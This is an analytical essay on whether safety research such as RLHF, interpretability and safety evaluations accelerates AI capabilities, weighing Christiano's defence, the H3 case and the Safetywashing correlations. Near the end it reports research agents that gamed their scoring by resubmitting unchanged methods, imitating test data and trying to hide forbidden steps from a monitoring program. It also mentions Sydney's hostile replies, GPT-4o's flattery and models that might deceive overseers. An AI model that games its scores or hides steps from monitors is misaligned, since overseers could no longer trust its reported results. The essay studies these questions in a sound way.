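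The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included some examples of the task. InstructGPT also made up information in 21% of tasks where it should have relied only on a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest version this way took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. But InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too, and when Ouyang and colleagues instructed it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

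ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it had used InstructGPT's methods on a newer model from the GPT-3.5 series and added conversations in which human trainers played both user and assistant. The chatbot had 100 million users by January, according to some estimates in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023), and Microsoft was building the technology into Bing and Office through a $10 billion deal with OpenAI.

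### How much more capable it made the models

RLHF could have sped up AI by making models more useful, by attracting investment, or by making later research easier. Only the gain in usefulness has been measured with any care, and the results depend heavily on the measure used.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured such improvements by their "compute-equivalent gain". This is the factor by which a lab would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a technique makes a model perform as well as one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

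They put InstructGPT's gain at more than 3,900, measured by contractors' preferences. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for a factor of more than 30, and reinforcement learning on top of it for a further factor of more than 130. The combined gain was more than 130 on three standard tests, one of truthfulness and two of summarising. There was little or no gain on many other tests.

The largest figure, 3,900 times, is a poor measure of how much RLHF sped up AI. A lab that doubled its training compute every six months would need about six years to increase it that much, and RLHF obviously didn't bring AI forward by six years. Davidson and colleagues call the preference measure overly optimistic because preferences are what the training aims to improve. They also warn that a large gain may only mean that extra compute helps little with the task. That seems to be the case here, since a well-written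 prompt also helped the original GPT-3 more than making it 130 times larger. Larger models contained more knowledge, but they were still trained to continue text rather than answer requests.

InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and they reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training back in. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a test that compares safety gains with changes in general ability. InstructGPT does fairly well on this test because the model became more truthful and hardly any more capable in general. But the same training made it far more useful to customers, so the main argument against RLHF has to be about its commercial effects.

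Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged those effects, writing that aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' requests. A lab could have responded by spending less on larger models, but OpenAI went on to invest in both alignment and larger models.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano worked on RLHF because he wanted researchers to get to the harder problems beyond it, such as that people can't always judge the consequences of what an AI system does, and that a system might behave well during training and turn against its overseers later. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it. He expected a working version to change that. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other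 in front of a human judge, also need much of the same machinery.

He answers the commercial objection first, writing that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more over time, but thought this would also make it more certain that somebody else would develop it. He also thinks it is generally unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

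His overhang argument is that avoiding RLHF would have hidden how capable language models already were. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once people discovered those capabilities. He would rather see the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, since a lower starting point leaves more room for spending to jump. Like Amodei, he believes that most useful safety work will happen once researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study. He concludes that these effects cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

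Christiano's overhang argument fits poorly with his first argument, because if RLHF added little to what imitation could do, avoiding it would have hidden little capability. He can use the overhang as a fallback in case critics are right that RLHF mattered a lot, but he can't give both arguments full weight. The fallback also assumes that investment would have caught up completely. If avoiding RLHF had delayed a surge of investment by ten weeks and faster spending afterwards had recovered seven, the delay would still have gained three weeks. And if ChatGPT brought in companies that would otherwise have stayed out, some of the lost time would never have been recovered. Christiano's claim that a week in 2018 was worth less than a week close to dangerous AI is stronger, because few people were using the earlier week to reduce risk.

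Another objection is that RLHF hides problems by teaching models to avoid things that look bad, even when a worse problem remains. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that if it didn't exist, companies would hide the same faults with cruder fixes. That is plausible, since a company with an embarrassing product will try whatever is available. He is less sure about the claim that RLHF produces more dangerous models than imitation does at the same level of usefulness, which he thinks is probably false but wants tested by experiment.

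One objection is that no approach of this kind can ever align advanced AI. Christiano grants that this would be powerful if true, because most of the benefits he claims would not exist. He thinks the arguments for it make failure plausible but don't come close to establishing that failure is certain. Remmelt Ellen's case depends on a similar premise.

In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who sped AI up most, though not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days, but he called both wild guesses.

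### The $10 billion objection

One commenter was "very confused" that Christiano could call RLHF commercially unimportant two months after ChatGPT appeared. The commenter attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, calling it the only substantial difference from GPT-3. They estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft. That figure is a guess about the whole industry, not the size of Microsoft's deal.

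That last claim is too strong. Christiano pointed out that the underlying model had improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. ChatGPT was also free, easy to use and made for conversation, while OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to software developers. He thought the public had not noticed how good language models had become, but would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

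OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, so on this view ChatGPT brought the surge of interest forward by a few months at most. But this estimates the effect of releasing ChatGPT, not of inventing RLHF. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview that OpenAI had also used its reinforcement learning methods on the first tuned versions of GPT-4, and that those versions had excited everyone who saw them. Without RLHF, GPT-4 might have made less of an impression too.

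The two sides came closer when they discussed how much money was involved. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2–5% of it. Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of that size. Another reader thought the total was inflated and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies, which would make $10 billion 20% of the total.

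Christiano and the commenter still disagreed about how to convert money into time. Christiano estimated that OpenAI would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks if it hadn't released ChatGPT. The commenter thought the delay would have been eight to sixteen weeks, because much of the new money would go directly towards AGI and because there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. The commenter attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. The table uses the illustrative rate of 0.1 percentage points of risk per month.

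| Whose estimate | What it covers | Acceleration | Risk added, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days | About 0.01 |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 0.02–0.09 |
| The commenter | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 0.18–0.37 |
| The commenter | RLHF's share, if it is half | 4–8 weeks | 0.09–0.18 |

RLHF would have been worth its side effects, even on the commenter's estimate of them, if it removed 0.3 points of risk, but not if it removed only 0.05 points. The two estimates for ChatGPT differ by a factor of four or more, but the safety benefit of RLHF may matter just as much to whether it was worthwhile, and neither side quantified that benefit.

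An estimate in weeks doesn't capture effects on competition or regulation. The commenter's greater worry was that more companies would enter the race. Microsoft and Google seemed less careful than the labs that had led until then, and their size might make regulation harder to achieve. Another reader replied that big companies sometimes welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that alarming new products can make the public want regulation.

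### ChatGPT without reinforcement learning

If imitating good conversations would have produced nearly the same chatbot, RLHF deserves little of the credit or blame for ChatGPT. Christiano thought the effect of imitation "would have been very similar". The commenter thought that good examples would have been much harder to produce, and that imitation gave less control over what the model said.

The most direct comparison comes from InstructGPT, whose contractors preferred the full 175-billion-parameter version to one with supervised fine-tuning alone about 73% of the time. That is a clear improvement, but the contractors were judging single answers, whereas ChatGPT's users could ask again if the first answer was poor.

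People arguing about ChatGPT often compared two other OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and the newer text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained only text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested real but modest differences. Another reader had found conversations with the older model unimpressive, then noticed on ChatGPT's first day that ChatGPT was much better. Neither observation isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data. The older model also depended on human feedback, since it had learned by imitating answers that people had rated highly.

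Plain imitation is likely to fall short because, as OpenAI explained, the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, while a human example reflects what its writer knows. If a trainer writes a correct answer about an obscure treaty that isn't in the model's training data, imitating it teaches the model to state details confidently about treaties it has no information on. When the model generates its own answers and people rate them, the raters can mark down invented answers.

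Schulman's account supports a position between the two. He told Patel that a single round of training on human-written examples would not have been enough. But if people had repeatedly edited the model's own answers and trained it on the results, they "could have gotten pretty close", though it would have been "non-trivial". He led the project and had no obvious reason to play down his team's method.

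The language model Orca was trained only to imitate answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues report that it roughly matched ChatGPT across a broad range of subjects despite being much smaller. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human feedback, so nobody could have built the first ChatGPT this way.

In early 2023 the commenter offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a natural experiment. Sydney had shocked users with hostile replies, and the commenter believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and called the result "economically unviable". This belief came from a guess by the writer Gwern. Another reader thought Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in a way that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney also searched the web, so users could plant pages for it to find. For these reasons, it is poor evidence about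 what careful imitation could have achieved.

Sydney's hostile replies illustrate a problem that average scores don't capture. One reader guessed that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to prevent terrible ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care most about the terrible ones, because a single hostile reply can end up in the newspapers. If the guess is right, a ChatGPT trained only with supervised learning might have impressed its testers almost as much, but OpenAI might have waited longer to release it.

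Christiano seems to have understated RLHF's commercial importance in his original post, but the evidence doesn't support giving RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT. OpenAI could probably have built a popular chatbot without reinforcement learning, with more months of work and more embarrassing failures.

### Whether another team would have built it

Christiano also replied that someone else would have used RLHF if his team had not. He named Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who moved to language models after GPT-3. Christiano said Schulman would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". The commenter answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided RLHF if people had convinced him that it removed a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

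Schulman's account to Patel mostly supports Christiano. He had worked on a model that used web browsing to answer questions, and after the first version it was clear to him that the next should hold a conversation, because people want to ask follow-up questions. That reason was about making a better product, and it would have applied whether or not a safety team existed. Schulman had also helped invent the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used.

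But the team that built ChatGPT didn't work independently of the safety researchers. It used InstructGPT's methods and some of its data, and OpenAI's list of ChatGPT contributors includes Long Ouyang, Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe, who had worked on InstructGPT. Schulman was also an author of the InstructGPT paper. His team would probably have built ChatGPT without the earlier work, but it would have had to solve problems that Irving's and Christiano's teams had spent years on.

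The commenter asked for better evidence, such as RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano's. Although GPT-3 had come out in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, the commenter knew of only one other lab with its own RLHF system, Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. DeepMind had also trained a chatbot called Sparrow on human preferences by September 2022, but Irving was one of the researchers, so neither case shows an unconnected group reaching the same result.

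That doesn't prove nobody else would have done it. Other companies could read OpenAI's papers, so they didn't need to invent the method themselves, and before ChatGPT they had less reason to hurry. Christiano argues that his team did the work before it was commercially important and that others would have done it once it was. If he is right, safety researchers gained several years to study the method, while products arrived only slightly sooner. This is a good argument for early safety work in general, because an idea's safety benefit and its side effect can differ in size.

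The early start helped less than Christiano had hoped. He conceded that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected techniques like debate to become interesting on much smaller models, but was off by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else while they waited for companies to develop RLHF. He called this the most compelling argument that his work hadn't had much impact. He also thought the best argument for a negative impact was that people worried about safety had helped to train language models at all, and that RLHF itself mattered less.

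### Human feedback in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from a different use of reinforcement learning. If a program can check an answer, by comparing a maths result with the known answer or running tests on code, a lab can reward the model directly for being right, without people's preferences or a reward model. Labs used this method to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Lambert, labs now use far more compute at every stage of training and are shifting more of it to tasks with checkable answers.

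Developers still use human feedback to train models on qualities that programs can't easily check, such as whether an explanation suits a child or a refusal is polite. But much of the feedback now comes from other AI models, and Lambert says that work on human preferences is evolving "far more slowly", outside the industry's main focus. Researchers have also found simpler substitutes, including a popular method that trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Lambert estimates that it achieves about 80% or more of the full method's performance.

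A critic could argue that RLHF also sped up the newer research on reasoning models. Labs use the same reinforcement learning algorithms on checkable tasks, and RLHF gave them early practice in running those algorithms on large language models. Irving's team had to build much of the necessary software. Christiano's and the commenter's estimates from early 2023 don't include this effect, because the reasoning models came later. The effect could be larger than the one on investment. But the algorithms came from research on games and robots, and the idea of rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't depend on human preferences. A lab that had never used RLHF would have started more slowly, but it would still have had strong commercial reasons to develop reasoning models.

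The side effects of new research now depend on which part of human feedback a safety team tries to improve. Making a chatbot slightly more polite is unlikely to make powerful AI arrive much sooner. But one direction Christiano recommended in 2023 was training AI systems to answer correctly where people can't easily judge the answer. A lab that solved this could catch mistakes that its staff would otherwise miss. It could also extend reinforcement learning from maths and code to subjects such as medicine or business strategy, where the lack of reliable checks limits its use.

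## Evidence from interpretability, evaluations and automated safety research

Training on human feedback changes a model, so it was always likely to make models more useful, whereas interpretability and evaluations mostly leave the model unchanged. They speed up AI only if someone uses what they learn from them to build a better model. A critic therefore has to show that a finding reached the people who design models and changed what they built. There is public evidence of this for one interpretability finding.

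### From induction heads to H3

Most large language models are Transformers, which process text in small pieces called tokens. Their attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described parts of these layers that they called induction heads. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed it the first time. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor", for example, the head helps the model predict "Okafor" after the next "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues argued that this mechanism might account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from the text in its input.

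Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Going from 1,000 tokens to 8,000 requires 64 times as many comparisons. State space models avoid this by carrying forward a summary of fixed size, so the same increase requires only about ten times as much computation. But in 2022 they still predicted text noticeably worse than Transformers.

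Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the work on induction heads to find out why. They gave small models two artificial tasks. In one, the model reads a string of tokens that includes a special marker, then sees the marker again and has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In the other, called associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3", then sees "a" and has to answer "2". Transformers solved both tasks, but the existing state space models didn't. Fu and colleagues concluded that those models couldn't remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens that are far apart.

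They designed a new layer, H3, to provide both. One part keeps the most recent tokens in order, so it can detect that the marker has just appeared. Another part can hold a token in memory for the rest of the text. The layer multiplies the signals from these parts with the current input, which lets it compare old tokens with new ones. The table gives results for small models on the two tasks, and for models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

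| Design | Marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces plus two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 plus two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between Gated State Spaces and the Transformer, so the diagnosis was good. But H3 with two attention layers beat the Transformer by 1.0 point, and this was the result that drew interest. Gated State Spaces with two attention layers beat the Transformer by 0.8 points, so for someone who only wanted the best model of that size, the new layer added 0.2 points.

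Induction heads were also only one of the ideas behind H3. Fu and colleagues took the multiplications from linear attention, a version of attention that needs less computation, and the state space models from several years of earlier work. They credit associative recall to a different paper. Much of their paper describes a faster way to run state space models on modern chips, which has nothing to do with interpretability. They needed it to train versions with up to 2.7 billion parameters. Even if Anthropic had published nothing, a team trying to replace attention would probably have asked what attention could do that its own design couldn't, but the Anthropic paper helped this team find a good answer sooner.

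### What became of H3

Magdalena Wache's *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as a real example of a worry that, as far as she knew, had been mostly theoretical. She added a second architecture, Hyena, which built on H3 and whose creators also thanked researchers who study how Transformers work. Wache thought the two papers would probably not bring powerful AI forward by much, and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the best available. She still changed her mind somewhat, because people had in fact used a better understanding of models to design new ones.

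The best-known successor is Mamba. *Mamba* (2023) tests whether models can copy certain tokens that appear at irregular intervals. Gated designs such as H3 helped only partly, whereas a new selection mechanism, which lets the current token affect what the model stores, solved the task easily. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls Mamba the result of years of work on state space models and cites H3 as one of several steps. Induction heads therefore contributed to H3, and H3 to Mamba, but other people's ideas contributed more at each step.

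State space models are also limited by their fixed-size summary of the text, which can't hold an arbitrarily long passage word for word. At some length, they will fail to copy a text that a Transformer could copy. This is one reason to keep some attention layers, and it limits how much a lab could gain by switching. But processing long texts with less compute would be valuable even to a lab that replaced only part of its attention.

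H3 shows that published interpretability research can contribute to capabilities. But it is hard to argue from this case that Anthropic's paper brought powerful AI forward by more than a few weeks, and the effect may well be close to zero.

### How typical H3 is

Lawrence Chan replied to Wache that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. Other teams had credited interpretability for capability advances, he wrote, but as far as he knew none of those advances had contributed to leading models. He thought nearly all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks are less effective than simply training larger ones. But as he and Marius Hobbhahn had argued when writing about publishing interpretability work, a few findings may matter far more than the rest. If one interpretability finding in 200 led to a major advance, there would still be a 78% chance that none of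 the first 50 had done so.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives a more generous account of what the field has achieved. Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, was responding to people who say that interpretability never improves models. He cites a 2013 study in which researchers developed a way to see which parts of an image a network responds to, and used it to find a record-setting image classifier. He also lists H3 and a related model called BASED, better methods for steering language models from the inside, and an improvement to image models that came from studying odd patterns in their internal activity.

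His most important example is how Transformers represent the position of each token in a text. Early methods worked poorly on long texts. According to Potts, researchers found better ones by carefully studying what Transformers learn, and these helped make possible the very long texts that current models can handle. Chan also mentioned better position methods, as one of the few pieces of added structure that had lasted. But Potts counts this work as interpretability only "in a broad sense", which includes informal analysis by engineers trying to make models better.

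On that broad definition, interpretability has advanced capabilities a great deal, but most of it isn't safety research and would continue if every safety team closed. The 2013 study, for example, came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. If the term covers only the work of the labs' safety teams, such as tracing the algorithms inside a trained model, the list of capability gains is much shorter, and H3 is near the top.

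Potts's essay is less helpful to defenders of interpretability on safety, where he writes that he has no success story to point to. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o model began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had analyzed the model's internals to detect or fix the problem.

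A commenter on Wache's post had made the same comparison more harshly, writing that if interpretability almost never improves capabilities in the long run, it improves alignment just as rarely, and that many more papers use it for capabilities. The commenter expected most new insights to go to capabilities, because alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it, and judged the field harmful overall. Other readers named some alignment methods that came out of interpretability, including ways to make a model more truthful or to edit a fact it has learned.

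One reply challenged this reasoning. If capabilities are easy to advance, engineers already have many ways to do it and one more may add nothing, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could help a great deal if alignment is hard. This is the replaceability argument again. For example, an insight might give capabilities researchers an eleventh way to make training cheaper and alignment researchers their first way to detect lying. It would appear in more capabilities papers but might still do more for safety.

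The commenter's practical advice is more convincing than the verdict on the whole field. The advice was to study something mainly useful for alignment, such as what a model values, rather than try to understand everything about how Transformers work. Induction heads came from the broader kind of research. Another reader objected that broad research may uncover dangers nobody knew to look for, which matters for the field's main purpose. Amodei argues that training could give a model the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power, and that these are hard to detect or prove while nobody can see inside the model. A tool that caught such a model would justify many capability advances like H3, but researchers can't know in advance which line of work will produce it.

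### When a safety test becomes a target

Evaluations can also speed up capabilities, because developers compete to score well on published tests. If a test measures something close to general ability, people trying to improve safety may end up making models more capable, or a lab may present a more capable model as a safer one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the second practice and tries to measure how many safety tests allow it.

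They took 26 chat models and combined their scores on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, giving more weight to the tests that best separated strong models from weak ones. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. On every safety test, a higher score means a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

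| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
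| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to obtain harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology questions | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. About half of the safety tests were therefore hard to distinguish from tests of general ability. QuALITY is especially relevant because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues argue that many methods from that research are really general capability improvements.

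Small differences in a test can greatly change its correlation with general capabilities. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% because it also rewards a model for getting more answers right. Tests of whether a model recognises moral norms had very different correlations from tests of how it acts. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the correlation rather than guess it from a test's purpose. Their example of misuse comes from a bias test, one part of which mainly tests reading comprehension and had a correlation of 76.8%. Google DeepMind had reported its models' higher scores on that part as evidence about safety.

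Ren and colleagues show that more capable models do better on many safety tests. They don't test whether people who work on those tests make models more capable, so the study doesn't prove that safety research speeds up AI. If a lab trains a larger model that it would have trained anyway, and advertises the higher TruthfulQA score as a safety achievement, the advertising misleads the public but doesn't speed up AI. This harm is close to what Remmelt Ellen calls perceived safety. The safety label speeds up AI only if it attracts money or researchers to capabilities work that wouldn't otherwise have had them. Ren and colleagues suspect that some researchers describe capabilities work as safety research to win grants, but they don't estimate how many.

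RLHF shows why a high correlation with capability doesn't settle what a particular method does. Across models, people's preferences correlate with capability, but InstructGPT's training made its contractors like its outputs far more while hardly improving its general capabilities. To detect a capabilities externality, a researcher has to compare the same model before and after applying the method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. Ren and colleagues reply that rules requiring this comparison tend to erode once a test becomes popular, because a developer can always get a higher score from a bigger model. They would prefer tests that don't reward model size.

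Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post in which the researchers defended the study, also objected that the more capable models were often newer and their makers may have done more safety work on them. This would produce a correlation even if greater capability did not improve safety. The large negative figure for WMDP would also change if developers started removing knowledge about weapons from their best models. The researcher who replied accepted that the correlations aren't causal and might not last, but called them a practical starting point for deciding which problems will remain as models grow. That seems fair, though the figures describe models available in 2024, so anyone choosing a project in 2026 would need to recalculate them.

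The post also distinguishes tests that researchers try to improve on from diagnostic tests, which only check whether a model has reached some threshold. Dangerous-capability evaluations are usually diagnostic, and the study wasn't about them. But a diagnostic test can also be used to train models. For example, a safety team might write 500 exercises in finding software flaws, each with a program that checks the answer, to learn when a model becomes dangerous. A lab that wants to sell a security product could use the same exercises for reinforcement learning. The safety team can reduce this risk by keeping the exercises from the engineers who train models, but then other labs can't use them to test their own models.

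### Drawing out a model's best performance

To find out what a model is capable of, an evaluator improves its instructions, gives it tools and somewhere to keep notes, and lets it try again when it fails. If the model has a 10% chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An evaluator who skipped this work could judge a dangerous model safe, because a criminal might be more persistent.

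The same work can make the model more useful. A method that lets it keep trying until it gets into a network may also let it keep trying until a customer's program runs without errors. The evaluator has found an overhang, meaning capability the model already had, and shown how to use it without retraining.

When an evaluator finds a way to get better results from a model, how much this speeds up AI depends on who else is looking for it. Product engineers, who far outnumber evaluators, have strong reasons to try better instructions, tools and repeated attempts, and users try them too once a model is public. An evaluator is unlikely to find general tricks more than a few weeks before they do. She may be further ahead if she has early access to an unreleased model or works in a specialised field that no product team has looked at yet. She can also report the score and keep the method private,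 though this makes her result harder for outsiders to check. The argument that evaluations speed up AI would be much stronger with a few documented products that began as an evaluator's tools.

### Safety research by AI agents

People did nearly all the work described so far. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of it. The study covered ten faults that public tests can measure, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to find a training method that would reduce it in a small open model.

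Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results and code, and kept going for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or to train on the tests. The scoring program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

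For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further checks also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people had worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Five agents cost at most $960 for 48 hours, or about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

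In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. The score covers only the same ten faults.

Very little in Chen and colleagues' procedure is specific to safety. The agents propose a method, train a model, check the score and try again, and someone could replace the deception score with a mathematics score. Chen and colleagues didn't test the agents on capabilities research. The code is public, but it probably wouldn't save a lab much time, since labs have strong commercial reasons to build such systems themselves. The paper's side effect is therefore likely to be small, even though the technique could speed up capabilities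 a great deal.

The bigger concern is that automation may help capabilities more than safety. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment could improve more slowly, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Researchers can tell within minutes whether a model has solved a mathematics problem, but they may need many long and expensive trials to find out whether it would betray its users during a week of unsupervised work.

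Some safety questions have no reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, argues that agents working on such questions could produce research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. A lab would then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. An automated capabilities researcher makes mistakes too, but they usually show up as a model that performs badly.

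The agents in Chen's experiment sometimes cheated. A monitoring system confirmed this in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated the tests, or tried to hide a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts, but they note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

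For measurable faults, the experiment is good news about the balance between safety and capabilities. In Ren's data, neither resistance to jailbreaks nor sycophancy improved as models became more capable, so a method that reduces these faults is likely to be real differential progress. However, the scoring program rejected methods that made a model less capable but not those that made it more capable. This check was meant to protect usefulness and wouldn't have caught a capabilities externality. Faster alignment work could also lead to earlier releases. If alignment training delays a model by six weeks and agents cut the delay to one, the lab can start earning from the model five weeks sooner.

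Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. On well-measured problems, then, a researcher who joins a lab to invent another training method may soon add little to either safety or capabilities. She could add more by finding faults that nobody can measure yet and writing good tests for them. The quality of those tests will matter more than it did when people did the optimising, because agents that make 150 attempts to raise a score will raise whatever the test measures. If it mostly measures general ability, they will be doing capabilities research.

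## Whether reports of dangerous capabilities set rivals to work

Interpretability findings and test exercises give rivals something they can use, but a report that a model can do something dangerous may give them no method. Remmelt Ellen argues that such a report can still do harm, because learning that something is possible may be enough to make others try it. Some physicists wanted to keep research on nuclear fission secret for much the same reason. It is less clear that this argument applies to frontier labs, which are already trying to build the most capable models they can.

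### What has to happen for a report to do harm

Four of Bostrom's types of information hazard are relevant here. *Types of information hazards*, which collects his definitions, gives a bomb blueprint and a deadly pathogen's genetic sequence as examples of a data hazard, where the danger lies in specific details. For AI, the equivalent would be a model's weights or a complete training recipe. Idea and attention hazards, the two in Ellen's argument, need no such details. In 2020, for example, merely suggesting that a language model could improve by practising on problems with checkable answers might have set a competent team to work on it. That would have been an idea hazard if the team had never thought of it, and an attention hazard if it had. A signalling hazard arises when an action reveals something about whoever takes it. If a lab delays a launch and hires thirty security specialists,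 its rivals may guess that it has a model worth stealing.

A report of a dangerous capability speeds up a rival only if the rival hears it, believes it, has the means to act on it, and would not have acted anyway. Suppose a rival is certain to hear a report, has an 80% chance of believing it, then a 50% chance of having the means to act, and a 10% chance of being one that would not have started on its own. The chance that all four conditions hold is 4%. If the report brings such a rival's work forward by a year, the expected acceleration is about half a month.

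Most companies with enough chips and engineers to act on a report of a dangerous capability are already looking for that capability, and most people who had never thought of it lack the resources to try. A report does the most harm in the rare case where it reaches someone who has the resources but has neglected the idea.

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish give a reason to expect more harm in biological research. Researchers who study biological threats are often better educated and more creative than the people who would use disease as a weapon, and probably far outnumber them, so they will think of attacks that the attackers would not. At a frontier lab, capabilities engineers outnumber safety researchers and are about as well trained, so a safety researcher is less likely to be the only person with an idea.

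Crawford and colleagues nevertheless treat fears about AI investment as the best example of an attention hazard. They argue that even useful ideas held by clever people can lead to a catastrophe if the ideas get enough attention and money. This kind of harm can happen without anyone learning anything new, if a board of directors moves a known idea from tenth on its list of priorities to first.

They also point out that people can gain the means to use information after it is published. When scientists put the smallpox genome online, nobody could build a virus from a sequence, but cheaper DNA synthesis has since made the sequence more dangerous. Reports about AI can become more dangerous in the same way. A training run that only two companies can afford this year may be affordable for twenty in a few years, and the report will still be available to them.

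### The al-Qaeda memo

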